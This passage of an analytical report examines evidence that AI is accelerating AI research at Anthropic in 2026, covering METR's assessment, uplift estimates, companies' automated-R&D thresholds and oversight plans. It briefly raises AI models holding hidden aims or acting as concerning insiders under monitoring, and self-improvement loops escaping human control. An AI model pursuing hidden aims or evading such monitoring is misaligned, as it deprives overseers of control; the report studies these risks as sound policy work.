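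The interviews are better evidence of how researchers reason than of who is right. Only one in seven of those invited took part, and Field and colleagues found many of them through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or through contacts in AI safety. The interviews also took place before any of the 2026 models existed. Participants pointed out that people who believe in an intelligence explosion tend to join the AI companies, and that academics risk their reputations by discussing one.

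Twenty of the 25 gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that can meaningfully speed up AI research. Half expected companies to keep them for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. The most common reasons given were wanting to stay ahead of competitors and the shortage of computing power. If companies do keep these models internal, their staff could see several years of steady improvement that the public would see all at once.

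## What do the measurements of 2026 show?

In 2026 Anthropic began to publish some of its internal data. The company says Claude's share of merged code was a few percent before February 2025, when it launched its coding agent, Claude Code. *When AI builds itself*, the source of the 80% figure for merged code, also reports the lines merged per engineer per day. These stayed level from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, and by the second quarter of 2026 had reached eight times the 2024 level.

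Neither figure measures research. A line of code counts the same whether it is part of a difficult fix or boilerplate, and Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

Claude does best when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns against treating these results as speed-ups of real training, because they depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is.

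Claude is weaker at deciding what to do. Anthropic's best model won 64% of the time at moments when the researcher had gone wrong. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. The extra code has also created a new bottleneck at Anthropic, because people have to review it.

### What eight times as much code implies

In a July 2026 note for METR, *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Thomas Kwa works out what the eightfold figure implies about research. He divides a researcher's job into coding and everything else, and assumes that each took half the time before AI, that AI speeds up only the coding, and that researchers divide their time sensibly.

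Let *a* be the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding, *M* the increase in code output, and *U* the labour uplift. With σ as the elasticity of substitution between coding and the rest of the job,

$$U = \left[\tfrac12 a^{\sigma-1} + \tfrac12\right]^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}}, \qquad M = \frac{a^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}.$$

Setting *M* to 8 gives one pair of values for *a* and *U* at each σ:

| σ | Speed-up of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
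|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

In the second row, AI has made coding 23 times as fast, but the rest of the job is a strong bottleneck, so researchers now spend most of their time on it. In the fourth row, AI has made coding less than five times as fast, and researchers spend most of the day coding because code can stand in for other work. In both rows, researchers produce eight times as much code, which implies that they work nearly three times as fast overall. The two results agree partly by luck, because the effect of σ almost cancels when *M* is near e², or 7.4.

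The figure rules out the strictest bottleneck, in which coding and the rest of the job have to go together in fixed proportions. With that bottleneck, even instant coding could only double the amount of code.

This measure is weak because a line of code in 2026 may be worth less than a line in 2024. In a METR experiment in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.83, Kwa's rough central estimate of this effect, leaves 4.4. If AI also speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the uplift falls to about 1.8 to 2.1. People also use AI to write things they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for watching a long experiment. Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

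A March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff produced a higher number, the fourfold labour uplift used in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration. Anthropic expects the true value was somewhat lower. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) gave little weight to that report's staff survey because the sample was small and calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. In one METR study, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

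Ryan Greenblatt also doubts the fourfold figure. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* sets out what it would have to mean: AI would be as useful as having every employee think, write, code and hold meetings at four times normal speed. He uses a simple rule to convert this into progress:

$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45},$$

where *L* is research labour and *C* is R&D compute. On this rule, Kwa's 2.83 makes software progress about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling it takes an uplift of 3.5. So there was no contradiction when Anthropic reported large gains for its staff in April 2026 but described the overall speed-up as "well short of" a doubling.

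### Was Mythos Preview a change of regime?

Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. Mythos Preview scored far above the trend line for earlier Claude models. Opus 4.7, which followed it, was closer to that line.

A single jump in scores can look like faster progress while it falls within the period being measured. Suppose scores rise by 15 points a year and one model adds a one-off 14. That year's gain is 29 points, or 1.9 times the usual rate, but the next year's is 15 again. If progress had lastingly sped up, scores would keep rising by more than 15 points a year after the jump.

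The return of Opus 4.7 is evidence against the leap being a new pace for all of Anthropic's models. Mythos was the first of a new, larger family of models, and a larger model can score higher without research speeding up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&amp;D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that one could argue from public models alone for a single jump at Mythos, with the same pace before and after. He thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out, because they continue to rise on a steeper line.

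dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of comments on the forum LessWrong, tested a mixture of the two by refitting the chart. With a jump at Mythos allowed, the slope afterwards is still 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the steeper line ten weeks later, to give staff time to put the new model to use, makes it 1.69. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 sit below the Mythos line, but Opus 5.5 is close to it, perhaps because Anthropic could by then train its smaller models on the larger one's output.

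The leap probably explains part of the apparent acceleration, but some remains when the leap is excluded. These fits use only a few models with wide error bars, and dprkay doesn't rule out that the whole pattern is noise.

### METR's assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside study of the question so far. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided its models for free.

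Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Readers therefore have to take much of the argument on trust. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

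METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The estimates behind that conclusion vary a good deal:

| What METR estimated | Progress relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI scores since October 2025 | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for that figure | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
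| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Values that would not surprise METR | about 1.3 to 3 |

The confidence interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in one analysis of the scores. The choice of analysis matters more at the low end, where 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration.

METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of its recent progress is only apparent. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would be a reason to trust its own series more. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

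METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. Other causes probably mattered more when progress first sped up in late 2025. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in several measures of capability around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. The timing suggests that this one came from a new training method, which would not have required AI to do the research.

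METR sees no obvious bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz points out, so outsiders can't tell whether METR expects chips to be plentiful or expects researchers to need fewer of them.

The result surprised people who had no wish to find it. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

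### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) starts from doubled progress and infers how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. She also thinks the result puts Anthropic past its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

Her starting point is that capability grows through both training compute and better software. If AI doubles the total while compute grows as before, software has to supply all of the increase. With software responsible for a fraction *s* of the earlier progress, it must now improve

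$$1 + \frac{1}{s}$$

times as fast. That is 3 if software used to supply half of the progress and 2.5 if it supplied two thirds. Cotra's own figure is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because AI may not have caused all of the speed-up.

A given speed-up in software requires a larger increase in labour, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra gives labour and experiments an exponent of one half each, so labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, it would have to rise 3.5 to 7.4 times.

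Faster progress uses up easy discoveries sooner. Hiring used to make up for this, but it continues at about the same rate as before, so the uplift has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new pace. Anthropic has kept up the faster pace for months, and Cotra guesses that the uplift is now about 10, though she says it could be substantially higher or lower. Anthropic's staff have informally estimated it at about 12.

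Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for each day outside. This differs from having ten times as many staff, because additional people get in one another's way and have to explain things to one another.

Her estimate is far above Kwa's 2.8, which describes the spring of 2026 and covers only coding. Kwa's figure implies that software progress is about 1.8 times as fast, and total progress about 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. Better models since then and help with work other than coding could explain some of the difference. But her estimate also depends on the assumption that R&D compute grew no faster than before. If compute grew in step with labour, much less labour would be needed.

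#### Extrapolating the speed-up

Cotra then asks what happens if the acceleration compounds. A naive extrapolation, she finds, implies superintelligence within a year.

A simple calculation illustrates how short such timescales are. Suppose the pace doubles each time Anthropic makes as much progress as used to take it two years, roughly the amount it made in the year to October 2026. Starting from twice the old pace, the following year would bring about 3.4 years of progress at the old rate. By the end of that year, the pace would be 6.5 times the old one, and about five months later the formula would give an infinite pace.

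Cotra's extrapolation depends almost entirely on this assumption. METR compared the rate before October 2025 with the rate after it, which gives one change of slope. Nobody can tell from one change how much progress the next will take, or whether there will be a next. dprkay thinks the pace was nearer 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. A steadily steepening curve like that would fit Cotra's extrapolation better, but with so few models, the curve and two straight lines fit the data about equally well.

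Her argument is also a reason for caution. If the uplift must keep growing just to hold progress at double speed, progress would slow again once the uplift levelled off at tenfold. The speed-up compounds on its own only if the gain is above one.

### How much of the speed-up did compute buy?

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiments have a separate compute budget. In *R&amp;D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, a reply dated 28 November, Tadepalli (2026) argues that Anthropic would have had strong reason to enlarge the experiment budget, because each extra chip for testing ideas is worth more when researchers produce several times as many of them.

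He uses Greenblatt's exponents. Suppose AI multiplies research labour by *K*. If the price of compute stays the same, a laboratory that spends its money well also multiplies R&D compute by *K*, and software progress rises by

$$K^{0.55} \times K^{0.45} = K.$$

Labour accounts for 55% of the increase and compute for 45%, measured in logarithms. Applying this split to the 80% that METR attributes to AI gives 44% to AI labour and 36% to compute, so AI labour's share falls below half. The remaining 20% comes from METR's other causes.

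The same reasoning would shrink Cotra's uplift. If labour and R&D compute rose together, tripling the speed of software progress would take a threefold uplift, which is close to Kwa's estimate, rather than a seven- to ninefold one. This doesn't account for research getting harder.

Tadepalli infers the growth in R&D compute from what a sensible company would do. Chips are in short supply, and each one used for research can't be used for training or paying customers, so the last units may have been expensive. *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Barlark's post, describes his test of this possibility. Labour's share of the increase rises from 55% to 80% only if each doubling of R&D compute makes the next unit about 2.5 times as expensive. In that case, Anthropic would have made less than a third of the adjustment it would make at constant prices, measured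 in logarithms.

The interviews partly support him. One Anthropic researcher told METR that the remaining bottlenecks were "ideas & compute" and no longer code. Hiring may also have contributed. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned it among the main causes. Another favoured a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

The disagreement with METR is partly about which effects to attribute to AI. If Anthropic bought chips for experiments because AI had made its researchers so productive, METR could fairly count the chips' effect as AI's. But a loop that has to run on fixed hardware can't buy chips, so only the labour part of the effect counts for that loop. The full effect applies to the wider loop, in which better models also bring in money for chips.

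Total revenue can mislead about this wider loop, because it can accelerate without any company growing faster. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so Anthropic's rising share would have accelerated the total even if both companies had kept growing at those rates.

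Anthropic could settle much of the argument by publishing figures for its R&D compute before and after October 2025. Its September 2026 proposal for public measurements includes how laboratories divide their compute.

### Have discoveries sped up?

Benchmarks test whether a model can do tasks that someone has already set. If AI is speeding up research, new discoveries should also arrive faster. In METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for a change of slope in public records from three fields.

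The sharpest change was in software security. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. Disclosures for the data-transfer tool cURL rose from 9 to 36 by late June. Serious flaws increased less than minor ones, and the number that attackers were known to exploit rose much more slowly than the total. Some of the rise may also reflect how much companies now spend looking for flaws.

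Cunningham and Rush found that progress in mathematics has probably accelerated, but the acceleration is hard to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers roughly doubled between January and July, but a paper doesn't necessarily contain a discovery. They also count three problems from well-known lists that AI helped to solve in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture, but they call this weak evidence of acceleration.

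The field closest to AI research showed no clear acceleration. Cunningham and Rush collected seven long records of improvement in algorithms:

| Record | What they found |
|---|---|
| Fastest training of a small language model (nanoGPT) | Five contributions from AI, a fairly small part of the total; acceleration unclear |
| Fastest training of an image classifier (CIFAR-10) | Latest recognised record set by AI, not unusually large |
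| Strength of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware | About 50 rating points a year, no acceleration |
| Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program | Gains of 13%, 9%, 13% and 0.6% in successive releases |
| Best solutions to a public library of optimisation problems (MIPLIB) | No acceleration |
| Theoretical limit on fast matrix multiplication | No acceleration, every step a human proof |
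| Compression of a fixed Wikipedia file | No new record since October 2023 |

This is hard to reconcile with the view that AI is making software progress several times faster, because the first two records measure training efficiency. Cunningham and Rush call it something of a puzzle, since researchers had reported that using AI on such problems brought gains with little effort or expense.

One possible answer is secrecy, because a company that finds a way to train models more cheaply gains more by keeping it secret than by entering it in a public contest. Google DeepMind has reported that its AlphaEvolve system sped up one important calculation by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. OpenAI has reported that its own model helped make text generation over 15% more efficient. Anthropic has limited how much its public model, Fable 5, helps with building frontier language models, so outsiders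 may be working with weaker tools than the company's staff.

The contests also had modest budgets, and hobbyists did much of the work. After decades of attempts, some of the records may have few easy improvements left. The public evidence neither confirms nor refutes a speed-up inside Anthropic, but it does show that good coding models haven't sped up every kind of algorithmic research that people can check.

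### What doubled speed says about the gain

The rate of progress can double while the gain is well below one if a laboratory keeps adding chips and staff, as Anthropic did in 2026. Even if AI caused all of the acceleration, that would show only that AI labour adds a lot to research effort. The gain also depends on how much effort the next improvement will need.

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson treats the result as strong evidence that full automation is near, but only moderate evidence that progress would keep accelerating afterwards on fixed compute. He now thinks the link from capability to research labour is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in labour. He raises his estimate of the link from effort back to capability only a little.

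The evidence is most open to dispute on the link from labour to total research effort. Davidson reasons that progress doubled when labour accelerated and compute did not, which rules out the strongest versions of the compute bottleneck. Tadepalli's reply, sixteen days later, undercuts the premise that compute did not accelerate. If R&D compute also grew faster, the doubling came from more of both inputs and is much weaker evidence of what labour could achieve without extra chips. Davidson had already allowed that compute could become a bottleneck later and that progress could slow without larger training runs, and he concludes that it could still go either way.

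Cunningham and colleagues' calibration gives a similar answer with the new numbers. On their estimate, the loop sustains itself if each extra point of capability raises research productivity by 15%, or by about 7% if software improves tenfold a year. dprkay reads the recent trend in AECI, Anthropic's index, as about 29 points a year. If Cotra is right about the tenfold uplift, all of it arrived over those 29 points, and a point on Anthropic's index is worth the same as one on Epoch AI's, then the uplift grew by about 8% per point. The table uses Greenblatt's exponents for the case where chips are fixed.

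| Increase needed per point | Gain with R&D compute fixed | Gain if R&D compute grows in step with labour |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 7% | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Staff were already getting some help from AI in October 2025, which would lower all four values. Most of the uplift may have come from the latest models, which would raise the current gain above these averages. A labour uplift of three instead of ten would roughly halve the four values.

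Only one of the four gains is above one, and it depends on both the fastest estimate of software progress and a supply of R&D compute that grows as fast as AI labour. With a fixed supply of chips, the average gain stays below one even if researchers at Anthropic are working ten times as fast as they would without AI.

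## Can a smooth crossing be detected and used as a line for action?

The speed of progress doesn't reveal when the loop crosses unity gain, so anyone who wants to act at that point needs another way to detect it. Burtsev therefore recommends estimating feedback and hardening over several development cycles instead of reading the slope of a benchmark chart.

AI companies have mostly based their lines for action on the speed of progress or on what a model can do. How far a speed line is from unity gain depends on *r*. In the simple laboratory from earlier, AI labour adds directly to human labour, research chips are fixed and λ is 0.6. Suppose software used to supply half of overall progress and larger training runs the other half, so that software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double.

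| *r* | Overall speed-up when the gain reaches one | Gain when overall progress has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | the gain never reaches one | 0.7 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 2.5 |

A line set at twice the old speed of progress comes before the crossing if *r* is 1.1 and well after it if *r* is 3. The stronger the runaway would be, the later the line comes relative to the crossing. If *r* is 0.8, a laboratory would reach the line but could not sustain the acceleration on fixed chips, though governments might still have good reason to worry about progress that fast.

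### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, contains the clearest example of a line based on speed. The policy reached version 3.4 in July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the policy's threshold for automated research. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline.

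The pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation, rather than more staff or compute, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. This last condition is the closest to a test of the gain, but a laboratory that keeps buying chips could meet it with a gain well below one.

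Anthropic has already had to clarify that its policy refers to doubling the growth of capabilities. Version 3.0 described compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, and Anthropic acknowledged that readers could take this to mean doubling either that growth or the productivity of researchers. The company said the clarification didn't significantly change the substance, but the two readings give very different dates. In March 2026 its research staff estimated their own labour uplift at about fourfold, so on the productivity reading Anthropic would have passed the line that spring even if they had overestimated the uplift by a factor of two.

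### From "not yet" to "met"

A line based on speed also addresses a criticism of Anthropic's earlier approach. METR reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. The argument didn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

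By the summer, the question was whether the speed-up had reached a factor of two. The public version of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic was less confident of this than before.

METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

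METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed it.

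Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it also had to describe the threshold to investors. Its position changed quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Where Anthropic stated its position | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | Faster, but not yet by a factor of two |
| 26 October | Stock-market filing | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
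| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had missed an acceleration before |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model doesn't meet the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It has met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two entries are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's research as a whole. But Anthropic didn't tell investors which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. METR had seen some of Anthropic's forecasts for future models but couldn't describe them because of the company's redactions.

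Four days before the second amendment, Cotra argued that Anthropic was already past the threshold, based on METR's public findings and the policy's wording.

### Turning an estimate into a yes or a no

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either Anthropic's or METR's figures. A yes-or-no rule based on such an estimate therefore needs a standard of proof. Suppose the estimate has a standard error of about 20%, roughly what the upper half of METR's confidence interval implies, and the true pace grows by half each year.

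| When to declare the threshold met | Estimate needed | Date compared with an estimate of 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| There is at least a 5% chance of a doubling | 1.4 | 10 months earlier |
| A doubling is more likely than not | 2.0 | same |
| A doubling is 95% certain | 2.8 | 10 months later |

One smooth curve can give dates 20 months apart even if nobody misreports anything. On the same assumptions, METR's main estimate of 1.9 implies about a 40% chance that the true figure is above two. The researchers who called a July crossing plausible but leaned against it were consistent, and their answer counts as a yes under the first rule and a no under the second.

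The estimate can also change for reasons other than a change in speed. Mowshowitz lists three successive figures from the autumn: at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.7 in the system card for a Haiku model, and 1.9 from METR. He attributes the last increase to the addition of recent internal models. An outsider who saw only released models would have estimated that Anthropic was further from the line on the same day.

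Benchmark scores also lag, because they show the results of research that laboratories have already done. If a measurement describes the average pace six months ago, and the pace is growing by half each year, a reading of 2.0 means the true figure is now nearly 2.5. If the pace is doubling every six months, the true figure is 4. This lag is a good reason for Anthropic's policy to count a doubling the company expects as well as one it observes. But outsiders can check a measurement much more easily than a forecast.

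The requirement that AI caused the speed-up can also be disputed. METR's figure of about 80% falls to 44% if, like Tadepalli, we count only AI labour and leave out the extra R&D compute that it prompted. Either figure could count as a substantial part. But someone arguing that Anthropic hadn't met the threshold could point out that the policy contrasts automation with growth in compute.

### What crossing obliges Anthropic to do

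At this threshold, Anthropic commits to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI. The roadmap is a public list of the company's goals in security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Crossing the line doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop or slow down.

Zinner describes several of these plans. Anthropic would record critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and concerning behaviour by human or AI insiders. It would systematically examine its models for bad values or hidden aims, using adversarial tests and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). It also aims to become better at finding ways round its own safeguards than all its bug-bounty participants combined.

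The policy also contains stronger recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the original filing the same way and adds that the company's core business plan depends on closing the research loop. The line therefore triggers closer supervision of an activity that Anthropic intends to speed up.

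Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy is "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change the roadmap, though the company says it will try to avoid making the goals less ambitious. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, for the Chinese technology site DoNews, that Anthropic told investors on 2 November it had no plans to let Claude design and build frontier models fully autonomously without meaningful human oversight and understanding. The company also said it was considering a policy update to preserve human control, according to the same article.

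Anthropic may have been able to declare the threshold met on expectations alone partly because the consequences were mild. If crossing it had required the company to stop training new models, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to wait for 95% certainty, and the same error bars would have justified the wait.

### Other companies' lines and a draft law

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also set thresholds for automated AI research, but they measure from different baselines. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels. A model reaches "High" if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.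 OpenAI says it would halt further development at "Critical" until it had specified adequate safeguards.

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind set its lower line at a substantial acceleration of AI progress, such as a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate. Its higher line was AI that could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost.

| Company | Line on speed | Baseline |
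|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twofold | Fastest sustained progress without significant AI help |
| Google DeepMind | Substantial, for example twofold | 2020–2024 |
| OpenAI ("Critical") | Fivefold, for several months | 2024 |

The baseline matters as much as the multiple. If progress in 2024 was one and a half times as fast as the 2020–2024 average, a laboratory that doubled its 2024 pace would be moving at three times that average. That pace would be well past Google DeepMind's example but less than halfway to OpenAI's number. It would match Anthropic's number if 2024 was the laboratory's fastest year without much AI help.

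OpenAI's fivefold line is also late if the aim is to act before unity gain. In the simple laboratory above, when overall progress is five times as fast, the gain has almost reached *r*, so any loop with *r* above about 1.03 would already have crossed. OpenAI's line makes more sense as a test for a runaway that has already begun. A fivefold speedup is harder to dismiss as measurement error than a doubling, since an error is unlikely to be large enough to turn twofold into fivefold.

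Lawmakers have also begun to consider limits on speed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer. The draft would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties.

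A legal limit on research speed wouldn't by itself move a laboratory back below unity gain, because the gain in Burtsev's model doesn't depend on speed. But improvements would take longer to build on one another, which would give people more time to respond. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and a laboratory working at twice the old pace would make three years of progress in that time.

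### Can a number on a smooth curve bind anyone?

A company could dispute a smooth crossing at every step, whereas a sharp break would be hard to deny. It can choose the baseline, ask for one more model's scores, or attribute part of the speed-up to hiring. If the threshold is 2, the company can say at 1.9 that it hasn't been reached and at 2.1 that the estimate is uncertain, and by 2.5 it may have rewritten the definition. Nothing dramatic happens at the crossing to make delay look reckless, and every laboratory can point to rivals that haven't stopped.

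Anthropic's record gives some support to this worry. The company clarified its threshold in version 3.1 and updated it again before the August report. It also told the public "not yet" when its private central estimate was just below two. But it gave METR access, let METR publish a disagreement, and then declared the threshold met without waiting for its current models to meet it. If Anthropic had been determined to use the error bars as an excuse, it could have waited much longer.

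A threshold can in principle be useful even when the crossing is smooth. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour works even though driving at 51 is hardly more dangerous. Legislators need some number, and drivers can plan around it once it is fixed. The limit binds because the police have an agreed way of measuring speed, drivers don't judge their own cases, and a fine doesn't require proof that an accident was about to happen. In AI research, by contrast, the company measures its own rate of progress and decides how much of the result to publish.

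Gradual change also gives more warning than a sudden break would. METR and Anthropic were arguing about a factor of two before they had to argue about five or ten, and a laboratory can prepare in stages. It might start recording all AI research activity at a speed-up of 1.5, bring in outside evaluators at two, and need government permission to go beyond three. With several thresholds, a measurement error makes one safeguard early or late rather than determining whether there are any safeguards at all.

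The warning is less useful if speed rises quickly between steps. If the pace grows by 50% a year, a laboratory takes 12 months to go from a factor of two to a factor of three. If the pace doubles every six months, it takes three and a half months, about the time between Anthropic's August report and its November declaration. In that case, governments would have to agree on the response to each step before any laboratory reached it.

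### What laboratories would have to measure and disclose

A line on gain would need different data from a line on speed. The left-hand column below gives Burtsev's list of the quantities that matter, and the right-hand column gives a record that a laboratory could keep for each.

| Quantity | Possible record |
|---|---|
| Effect of better AI on later research productivity | Results from teams that receive a newer or an older model at random |
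| Share of the gains that reach the next system | How many AI-made improvements survive review and enter the next model |
| Length of the development cycle | Time from a discovery to the day staff start using a model that contains it |
| Research productivity for given resources, and how fast it falls | Human work, AI labour and R&D compute behind each equal gain in efficiency |
| Transfer between organisations | Share of a model's improvements that began elsewhere |

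Most of what companies publish today concerns the first row. In *When AI builds itself*, for example, Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, as judged by another Claude, up 50 percentage points in six months. Staff also correct Claude or take over from it less often than they did a year earlier. These figures show that AI is helping more, but they don't measure how much harder the next improvement will be, which is the other factor in the gain.

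Even if a laboratory knew both the strength of feedback and the rate of hardening to within 30%, a measured gain of one could mean a true gain anywhere from 0.5 to 1.9. A trigger based on gain alone would therefore be harder to apply than one based on speed. It would be more practical to use speed as the trigger and estimates of gain to judge how urgent the response is, since a doubling with a gain of 0.6 leaves more time than a doubling with a gain of 1.5.

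For the trigger to work, a company would have to fix the baseline and the standard of proof in advance. It would also have to disclose when its staff began using each internal model. Brinsa calls that date one of the most useful in METR's assessment, because an unreleased model can already be helping to build its successor while the public record ends with the previous generation. The company would have to disclose its R&D compute and headcount too, because without them nobody can separate the effect of AI from the effect of spending.

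Anthropic has a real reason to withhold some of this. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Helping them do so would defeat the purpose of the threshold. But the public can know how far the pace has risen without those details, and a regulator could examine the rest in confidence. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the company. The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would give the government similar access without a subpoena.

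Forecasts need a different arrangement, because Anthropic's declaration is based on them. A company could give its forecasts to an outside evaluator and publish them a year later, once they no longer help competitors. Readers could then see whether the company had expected too much or too little acceleration, and judge its next declaration accordingly.

The tests are also reaching their limits. METR said that Claude Mythos Preview was already at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks, and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Randomized trials with older models would avoid that limit because they compare real projects instead of scores on a fixed test. But they would slow down some of a laboratory's teams during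 the trial, so a company in a close race is unlikely to run them unless its rivals have to do the same.
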